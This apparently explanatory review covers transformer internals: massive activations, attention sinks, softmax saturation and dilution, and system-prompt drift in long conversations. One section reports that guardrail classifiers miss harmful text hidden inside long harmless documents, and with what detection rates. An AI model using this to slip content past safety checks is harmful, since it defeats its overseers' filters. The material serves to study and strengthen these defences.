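Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" to mean one coordinate of one token's vector in the residual stream, and they call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama-2-7B had about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

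In this model, massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token has them. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The values can exceed 15,000 in Llama-2-70B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that those in Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can store, about 65,500, so the software recorded them as infinity.

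To test whether the models depend on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
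| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The models therefore depend on the massive activations, but the same constants work for every text, so these activations carry almost no information about the input. They cannot store an instruction, and could harm one only through their effect on the rest of the vector.

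### How a spike becomes a sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (the first author is a different Sun) trace massive activations through the whole network and call the tokens that have them spike tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the large values appear in block 4 of 64, the feed-forward half of layer 2, and disappear in block 62, the feed-forward half of layer 31.

The process starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives it a weight of 1, and the early attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it whatever text follows. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, *s*. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary became spike tokens when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so in other positions. The vectors for full stops and line breaks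 turn towards *s* in a similar way, because in the early layers many heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested this starting point by blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything but itself. The token became a sink in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They argue that other tokens average many value vectors, which evens out their differences, while the first token has nothing to average with and stays unusually far from the mean. Increasing another token's distance from the mean also made it a sink, but making its vector longer did not.

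Next, the feed-forward block in layer 2 amplifies whatever points along *s*. Its output in coordinate *k* is approximately

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where *h̃* is the token's normalised vector and *λ<sub>k</sub>* is a gain that is very large for a few coordinates. The square arises because this type of feed-forward block multiplies two projections of the same input. If one token lies ten times further along *s* than another, its output is a hundred times larger. The high-gain coordinates share nearly the same *s*, which explains why they all spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

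The residual stream then carries the large values forward. Later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, so the large values change little until block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

In the layers between, each block receives a normalised copy of the vector. Suppose a spike token's vector has coordinates of 2,500 and −1,500, and its other 4,094 coordinates are about 0.2. Normalisation in its basic form rescales the vector to a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. The spikes become about 55 and −33, and the other coordinates become about 0.004. In a token without spikes, coordinates of 0.2 would become 1. The spike token's own content therefore reaches the next block at less than half a percent of its normal strength.

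Real models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned weight, which reduces the contrast. Li and colleagues found that the largest coordinate of the first token in Llama-2-7B was still 263 times the average after this step.

The remaining vector is nearly the same for every spike token, whatever the word. Each head computes its key from this vector, so the key is also nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other words. These heads use the spike token as their sink when there is nothing useful to copy. In other heads, the fixed key has no such advantage, and attention depends on the meaning of the text.

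### A single coordinate as the trigger

The formula above assumes that SiLU, the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block, passes a spike token's values through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama-2-7B, where the values before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

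Mao and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, a large value in a single coordinate of the vector that enters the block. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In a sequence of five random tokens, the first token's value there was 8.8, and the others' were between −0.8 and 1.0. They also fed the block vectors of random numbers. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. Each of the six models has one such coordinate, in a different place. Once the value there is large enough, the output grows with its square, so this account still includes quadratic amplification but doesn't need the assumption about SiLU.

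This lets researchers turn the spike on or off to test whether it causes the sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in each of ten sentences and measured attention in the next layer. With the original value, the first token received 89% of the attention on average. With a sufficiently negative value, the token's massive activations disappeared and its share of attention fell to about 46%.

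The spike therefore causes much of the sink in this layer. The remaining 46% is harder to interpret because the average includes positions near the start of the sentence, which have few tokens to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would get 29% even if every head spread its attention evenly.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalisation step amplifies the first token more than others and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. Strong sinks appear in the next layer. They draw the stronger conclusion that sinks result from this collapse of the first token's vector and are not an artefact of softmax. This may be how a trained model produces its sinks, but it does not show that a model trained differently would need massive activations to have them.

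### Sinks without spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each, and changing one design choice at a time. They counted sinks using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, but allowed the sink to be any token in the first half of the text.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
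|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 instead of 32 of dimension 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
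| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training only on predictions after position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalisation are the clearest evidence that sinks do not depend on massive activations. They reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40, yet sinks stayed about as common or became more common, and the models predicted text at least as well as before. The squashing function, DynamicTanh, limits each coordinate separately, so it cannot turn a few huge values into a nearly constant vector. The first token still became a sink in the model that used it, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify how.

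Small heads removed most sinks but made prediction worse. Perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3, an increase in loss of about 0.11. Part of this increase came from reduced total attention capacity, since the loss rose by only about 0.06 when that capacity was held constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key separate from the keys of ordinary words.

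The last two rows instead show larger spikes and fewer sinks. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small, the largest activation tripled while the share of heads with a sink fell. The result looks even more striking for the model trained only on later positions, but the researchers counted sinks in sequences of 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to predict anything at such early positions. Its sinks may be more common in long texts.

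These experiments show that sinks do not always depend on massive activations. A head needs a key that is distinguishable from the others, and ordinary normalisation makes massive activations a convenient way to produce one. A model that learned to form sinks this way does rely on massive activations, which is why removing the spike weakens the sink in Llama-3.2-1B.

Attention sinks may also contribute to massive activations during training. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) found that attention sinks concentrate the gradients, which are used to update a network's parameters, and they interpret massive activations as a response to this concentration. Massive activations could reduce these gradients because the gradient that passes back through a normalisation step shrinks as the vector being normalised grows.

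### Do massive activations have a function of their own?

If sinks can exist without massive activations, the activations may be a by-product or serve another purpose. Sun, Chen and colleagues think they supply a constant that attention needs. In Llama-2-7B, the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. When the researchers gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value to supply this constant, the model performed equally well and developed no massive activations.

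*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks limit over-mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit it between ordinary tokens and the sink. In one experiment, suppressing massive activations made the sinks disappear, but also removing the sink token's value vector brought them back. This fits the earlier finding that models put spare attention where it adds least to the output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) gives massive activations a larger role. It proposes that models mix information broadly in early layers, compress it in the middle layers and refine it in the final ones, and that massive activations control these phases.

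Hybrid models help test whether massive activations serve attention. Most of their layers use linear attention, which stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size, and some use full softmax attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these models peak just before each full-attention layer. In hybrids with few full-attention layers, the activations largely vanish soon afterwards. As full-attention layers become more frequent, the activations persist from one such layer to the next, and the pattern comes to resemble the long plateau in an ordinary transformer. The same organisation appears in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

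Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The peak moved with the layer. This is good evidence that full attention, rather than something else at a certain depth, causes the massive activations.

They then deleted the four largest coordinates of the first token at the input to every full-attention layer in six trained hybrid models. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on the hardest of three tests of finding information hidden in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. In the two models where they deleted four random coordinates instead, performance stayed close to normal.

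These models became much worse at finding information in their input without their massive activations. If massive activations made models overlook text, deleting them should have helped. But the deletion also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 11.6 to 20.1, so some of the decline in retrieval probably reflects general damage.

### What a spike token loses

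Massive activations hide the content of the tokens that have them. Qwen3-4B is a good example because it has no BOS token, so the first token of a plain text input is an ordinary part of the text. Shi and colleagues gave the model inputs from different tasks and found that, after layer 7, the first token's vector was almost the same for all of them. That position therefore gives later layers very little information about which word was there.

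However, this direct loss affects few tokens. In a model that starts every input with BOS, the first token has no content to lose. A chat template normally starts with a special marker, before the system prompt. The other spike tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks and words like "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training favours such tokens because the model would lose more information if it used a meaningful word for this purpose.

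Even if the first token is a meaningful word, its information is not necessarily lost. In Llama 2 7B, two attention blocks can copy that information to later tokens before the spike appears in the feed-forward half of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues think this may be why massive activations appear only after a few layers. The information also remains in the residual stream, though normalisation makes it almost invisible. The last attention block could in principle read it after block 62 cancels the spike, but little of the network is left to use it.

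A full stop at the end of a safety rule is slightly different because it can attend to the whole rule, and a model might use its position to store a summary. If the full stop becomes a spike token, later layers can't read much of that summary. They can still read the rule from the positions of its words, so the model would lose only one way of accessing it.

None of these studies shows a model disobeying a meaningful instruction because one of its tokens became a spike token. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who weakened the first token's rigid vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Before each later attention block, they set some of the vector's coordinates to zero, choosing those with the largest normalisation weights. Zeroing 70% of the coordinates raised the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model needlessly refuses safe requests, from 66.2 to 74.0. It also improved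 the score on Sorry-Bench, which tests responses to harmful requests, from 3.18 to 2.74 (lower is better). But zeroing 30% worsened the Sorry-Bench score to 3.48, and zeroing all of them cut average accuracy on five general tests from 64.4% to 37.9%.

The first token's vector evidently affects when the model refuses. But that vector was almost constant to begin with, so the change in refusals doesn't show that the vector had been hiding a rule. A direct test would compare how often the model obeys an instruction when its decisive word comes first and when a neutral token is inserted before that word. The experimenter would also need to suppress the spike without disabling the sink, because the general damage from disabling it could hide the effect.

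Content loss would be more worrying if it affected ordinary words deep inside a prompt. The secondary sinks in some Qwen models come closest to this, because they form only after their tokens could have absorbed information from the surrounding text. But nobody has yet shown that a model loses the content of an instruction when a secondary sink forms inside that instruction.

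## What are softmax saturation and attention dilution, and can they be prevented?

Saturation and dilution describe how a head divides its attention among all tokens, whereas attention sinks and massive activations are properties of particular tokens. A head is saturated when one token has a weight near 1 and the rest have weights near 0. It is diluted when so many tokens share its attention that none gets much. People sometimes call both conditions "saturation", although they are opposites. Either could make a model neglect an instruction.

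### One formula for both conditions

Take a token with score *s*, and let *R* be the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. The token's weight is *a* = e<sup>s</sup> / (e<sup>s</sup> + *R*). If its score changes and the others stay fixed, the weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{ds} = \frac{e^{s} R}{(e^{s}+R)^2} = a\,(1-a)$$

This sensitivity is largest, at 0.25, when the token's attention weight is 0.5, and it falls to zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

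Now suppose that an input has *n* tokens and that one of them has a score *d* higher than its *n* − 1 rivals, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-d}}$$

| Lead *d* | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| 15 | 0.99997 | 0.997 | 0.77 |

The top row shows dilution. The token matches the query as well as before, but its weight falls from 0.60 to 0.015 when the input grows from 100 tokens to 10,000. The bottom left cell shows saturation, with a weight of 0.99997 and a sensitivity of about 0.00003. To keep half of the attention, a token needs a lead of ln(*n* − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. Several of the remedies below rely on the fact that this lead grows slowly with input length.

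Sensitivity is low in both conditions, but a diluted token needs a smaller increase in score to regain weight. If the score of the token with a weight of 0.015 rises by one point, its weight rises to 0.039. In the saturated head, each token other than the top one has a weight of about 0.0000003, and its score would have to rise by about 15 points to match the top token's.

In practice, the other tokens' scores differ, but the formula still limits their combined attention. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) states that if the top score exceeds every other score by at least Δ, the other tokens together get at most (*n* − 1)e<sup>−Δ</sup> of the attention. *Echo* (2026) derives that, with the keys and values held fixed, a head that gives all of its attention to one token does not respond to small changes in the query. Softmax only approaches this state, but a head close to it produces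 nearly the same output whatever the current token's query is.

A dormant head that puts almost all of its attention on a sink is saturated by this definition. Models use this state to switch a head off, so a saturated head is not in itself evidence of a fault.

### Saturation during training

Most research on saturation is about training. A gradient that passes through a saturated softmax is multiplied by numbers close to zero. According to *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), this can slow or stop learning.

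Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found a different problem, in which heads concentrate their attention on very few tokens and training becomes unstable. They measured the spread of each head's attention by its entropy, −Σ *a* log *a*, which is zero when one token has all the weight and log *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, doubling the usual learning rate drove the entropy close to zero, and training diverged. Low entropy also accompanied unstable training in translation and speech recognition.

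To test whether low entropy was a cause of unstable training, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention scores by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to almost zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than without the intervention.

Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector) and multiplies the result by a learned number. This stops the attention scores from growing out of control. The standard model diverged in seven of the eight combinations of training settings they tried. With σReparam, all eight runs succeeded and averaged 81.4% accuracy.

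This is good evidence that sudden saturation can ruin training, but vanishing gradients don't explain the damage well, because Zhai and colleagues observed unusually large gradients during entropy collapse. They measured gradients across the whole network, which can be large even when the derivative of the softmax step inside a head vanishes. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* proposes a similar chain of events, in which growing attention matrices inflate the scores and saturate softmax, but only as a plausible mechanism for unstable training.

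### Saturation in trained models

Saturation can also harm a model after training. *SSA* (2025) examines small transformers that must infer a function from a list of numbers. One 12-layer model received the function *f(x)* = *x* and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. It should have returned the same numbers, but it predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. The 100 produced a very long vector, and heads that needed to compare many tokens put nearly all their attention on that token.

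This particular failure is unlikely in a language model, because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and a user can't insert one whose vector is a hundred times longer than any it was trained on.

These studies cover image classifiers, translation, speech recognition, text prediction and toy functions. None concerns safety or tests whether a saturated head makes a model overlook a rule or comply with a harmful request. To show that, a study would have to find that the heads that normally attend to the rule had saturated on something else, and that reducing their scores made the model follow the rule again. Safety systems provide at least some direct evidence on dilution.

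### Why attention must eventually disperse

The formula above might suggest that a model could avoid dilution by giving important tokens a large enough lead. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no fixed lead is enough. Suppose that all of a head's scores lie between two constants, *m* and *M*, however long the input is. Then each of its *n* weights satisfies

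$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-(M-m)} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\,M-m}$$

The upper limit follows because the numerator of softmax is at most e<sup>M</sup> and the denominator, a sum of *n* terms, is at least *n* e<sup>m</sup>. The lower limit follows in the same way. The dispersion lemma is the result that, as *n* grows, every weight must shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/*n*.

The lemma requires bounded scores, and Veličković and colleagues also proved that the scores are bounded in a large class of transformers. If the vocabulary is finite, the input vectors lie in a bounded region. A continuous feed-forward block maps one bounded region to another, and an attention head only averages vectors, which keeps them within the same bounds. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, and so do their dot products.

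How soon this matters depends on the spread *M* − *m*. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of computer code and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one, where it ranged from 0.09 to 32.7. With a spread of 5.8, no token in an input of 100,000 tokens can get more than about 0.3% of the attention. With a spread of 32.7, the lemma sets no useful limit until the input has more than 100 trillion tokens. So although attention must eventually disperse as the input grows, some heads could remain sharp at any length that people actually use.

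The lemma also applies to single tokens, not to groups. If a tenth of the tokens in every input are relevant, together they can keep a constant share of the attention however long the input gets. A short instruction that occurs once can't, because it makes up a smaller fraction of the input as the input grows.

In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 70.1% on sets of 512 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, and its attention spread out as the sets grew.

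### Over-squashing

Information can also get lost between layers. This is called over-squashing in research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between items. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the number of items that can influence a given one grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the vector that holds their information stays the same size, so some of it gets distorted or lost.

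In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues applied the idea to language models, a year before Barbero's work on over-mixing. They bounded how much a small change to one input token can affect the vector at the final position. Like the over-mixing bound, theirs is a sum over routes weighted by attention, and it treats the attention weights as fixed.

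Early tokens have far more routes to the final position than late ones, so over-squashing gives no reason to expect text at the start of an input to lose influence first. If anything, the number of routes favours early text, although this only raises the upper bound on its influence and doesn't guarantee that it has any.

Barbero and colleagues also proved a more extreme result, which they call representational collapse. It concerns two sequences that are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token at the end. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the model can't distinguish them at all. In Gemma 7B, with sequences of repeated digits, the difference was close to the limit of that precision at about 50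 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

They found related failures in Gemini 1.5. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, the model began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first, or when it was given a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one. The effect of the hint suggests that the model could still recover the zero from its input. These inputs are artificial, and the theorem about repeated tokens has little bearing on an instruction in ordinary prose.

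### Long text and competing text

Dilution depends on the other tokens' scores as well as their number. In the table above, a token with a lead of 15 keeps 99.7% of the attention among 10,000 tokens. Irrelevant text may therefore do little harm if its scores are low enough.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to recall the code. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral text, such as random words, or other sentences about secret codes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral text stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32,000 tokens. With other sentences about secret codes, it fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

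The second result is less alarming than it looks, because Liu drew the subjects of the competing sentences from a list of 51 nouns. An input of 32,000 tokens therefore contained about 50 other codes for the same river. Nothing marked which code was correct, so even a model that read every sentence perfectly could only guess. Accuracy was 97% to 100% on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that had competing sentences but happened to contain no contradictory code.

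Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received in the eight heads that attended to it most. Across 126,473 trials, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' error, depending on the model, while input length explained 2% to 8%. Among inputs that contained no contradiction, attention explained only 2% to 10%. The study gives good reason to doubt that length alone makes small models miss a fact, but weaker evidence about what dilution does, because most of the failures it recorded involve contradictory facts.

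### Safety classifiers and long inputs

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and gave them to 15 guardrails. On average, the guardrails recognised 76% of the harmful texts in inputs of about 250 words, but only 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words. Their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed. WildGuard-7B's detection rate for harmful texts fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 84% to 69%.

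To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs entirely with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%. This control is useful but imperfect, because thousands of repetitions also give the guardrail far more evidence of harm than the short version did.

They then measured attention inside six guardrail models. As the harmless text grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the attention that the final token gave to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five. This drop was much smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so the models still gave the harmful text disproportionate attention. Lower attention to the harmful text correlated with a weaker preference for the answer "unsafe", even after they controlled for length.

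Two interventions tested whether this attention affects the verdict. Letting the guardrail see only the harmful text raised detection from 48% to 70%, whereas showing it an equal amount of random harmless text lowered detection to 24%. Chen and colleagues also multiplied the attention to the harmful text by eight in the heads that best distinguished it from its surroundings. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the 51 points lost. The rest of the loss may depend on other heads or on earlier positions. A guardrail might also classify the input as a whole and treat a mostly harmless document as safe.

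The simplest remedy, splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one, worked best. It improved the average result of the six guardrails by 22% across five benchmarks, compared with 13% for sharpening the attention of selected heads. Splitting suits a classifier because it can flag an input if any piece is harmful. It is harder to apply to a chat model whose answer has to combine a rule, a request and a document.

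### A million tokens of documents

The most detailed study of dilution is *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* It trained BlockSearch, a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, to read a collection of short documents and a question, then write the four-digit code of the document that answers it. Each training collection had 256 documents. On web search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, BlockSearch chose the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens). The proprietary model Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

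In layer 19, where BlockSearch's answer begins to form, the right document supplied 91% of the attention output with 500 documents but 1% with 10,000. The output shrank by only about a third because content from wrong documents took the right document's place. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. So some heads ranked the right document first but gave it too little weight to determine the answer.

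The researchers' own measurements show that the larger number of documents directly explains less than half of the collapse, although the researchers attribute it to dilution. In the six heads of layer 19 that do the searching, the median weight of the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, a drop in odds by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents would account for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the others.

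In BlockSearch, documents cannot attend to each other, so a document's keys are almost the same in a small collection as in a large one. The drop in the document's score must therefore come mainly from the query. Earlier layers had probably already mixed content from many wrong documents into the question's vectors, which made the query in layer 19 a worse match. If so, dilution in one layer causes further dilution in the next, and the simple formula underestimates the damage.

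### Scaling the scores with length

Multiplying all of a head's scores by a number greater than 1 makes its attention sharper. A fixed multiplier only postpones dilution, because the scores remain bounded and the dispersion lemma still applies. Veličković and colleagues tried a multiplier that depends on the entropy of the head's attention. In their task of finding the largest item in a set, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% for sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% for sets of 16,384. They point out that making a trained model's attention as sharp as possible would lower its accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

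Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed a multiplier that grows with the input. To find its form, Nakanishi trained a model that could learn a separate multiplier for every input length, and the learned values followed the logarithm of the length. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies each score by *s* log *n*, where each head learns its own *s*. For a token that leads *n* − 1 equal rivals by *d*, the weight becomes

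$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sd}} \approx \frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-sd}}$$

As the input grows, the weight approaches 1 if *d* is greater than 1/*s* and 0 if *d* is smaller. With *s* = 0.43 and a lead of 5, the weight is 0.995 for 100 tokens and 0.99997 for 10,000. Ordinary softmax would give 0.015 for 10,000 tokens. Scaling thus counters dilution by moving the head towards saturation. This is useful if the right token has the highest score, but if an instruction scores lower than the text around it, scaling takes even more attention away from it.

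Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in longer texts. The standard model failed beyond short lengths, while the model trained with Scalable-Softmax succeeded fairly reliably at about ten times its training length. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax during or after pretraining improved much less. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Nakanishi also changed the models' position encoding without retraining them, which impaired the standard model even on short texts.

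### Selecting documents first

Another remedy is to remove most of the competing tokens before applying softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* uses the attention scores in layer 16 to rank all the documents, then lets the later layers attend only to the top 256. It compares this method with Scalable-Softmax, a learned sink, and a dense retriever, which is a conventional search model that turns each document into one vector. The table shows how often each system's top-ranked document was correct.

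| System | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | Natural Questions, 8,607 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With a learned sink | 96.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| With Scalable-Softmax | 95.5% | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| With preselection | 96.0% | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| With both | 95.5% | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Dense retriever | 95.5% | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

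A few of these figures differ by one or two points elsewhere in the paper. The sink helped little because it cannot raise the right document's weight relative to the others. Scalable-Softmax recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the right document's weight was still only 0.019 in the searching heads of layer 19.

Preselection alone gave the best results in two of the three large collections. It also reduced the number of documents reaching the later layers to the number used in training, so some of the gain may come from matching the training conditions rather than from less dilution. With 10,000 documents, preselection kept the right document for 96% of the MS MARCO questions, but the model chose it only 18.8% of the time. Most of the errors therefore occurred in choosing among the 256 documents that preselection kept, many of which the researchers had picked because they resembled a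 right answer.

### Giving irrelevant tokens a weight of zero

Softmax dilutes attention because every token gets a positive weight. Entmax, an alternative function, can set weights to exactly zero:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)\,s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here *α* is a number greater than 1 that controls how many weights are zero, the brackets turn negative values into zero, and *τ* is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As *α* approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. With *α* = 1.5, tokens A, B and C from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, get weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Adding 10,000 more tokens with a score of 0 does not change these weights. Under softmax, the same addition would reduce A's weight from 0.67 to 0.0007.

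Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, proved that entmax can keep attention concentrated at any length if the number of tokens above the threshold grows slowly enough. It can also reduce over-squashing, because it removes any route that passes through a zero weight. Their version, ASEntmax, adds a multiplier that each head adjusts to the length and content of the input. After training on 64-token sequences, it reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a task of recalling which items belong together. In language models, it improved retrieval at eight times the training length.

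Computing a score for every token still takes a lot of computation, so *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) combines entmax with preselection. The method summarises each block of text, uses entmax to choose the relevant blocks, and applies softmax to the tokens inside them. The number of blocks it chooses varies with the query, unlike the number in a fixed shortlist. After further pretraining, language models with this method matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the text, and ran up to 3.3 times as fast as a leading implementation of full attention.

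These methods preserve attention to whatever scores highly, which may not be what the deployer or user considers important. With entmax, a safety rule that scores below the threshold in an attention head gets a weight of exactly zero there, and a slightly higher score would not change this unless it crossed the threshold.

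## Why do models stop following a system prompt in a long conversation?

A system prompt usually appears once, at the start. If later text dilutes the attention it receives, the prompt should lose influence as the conversation grows. But a longer conversation also adds recent text that the model may imitate and requests that may conflict with the prompt. Some software also shortens long conversations, which can delete an instruction. Any of these can make the model break a rule, and only some experiments can distinguish between them.

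### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first measurements of this decline in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program, such as a language detector. In 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-chat followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

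Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system prompt in one head of Llama-2-7B. The total dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply. Dilution alone would not produce this pattern, because a head that spread its attention evenly would give the system prompt a smaller share with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own text stays close to the directions of the system prompt's vectors, while the other speaker's text adds new directions. This is thin evidence that attention causes the drift, since it comes from one head in a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured in detail.

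Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the attention to the system prompt in every head. If the system prompt's tokens have a total weight of *π*, the method raises it to *π<sup>k</sup>*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and rescales the individual weights:

$$\alpha'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

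With *π* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the system prompt's share rises to 0.32, and every other token keeps 76% of its weight.

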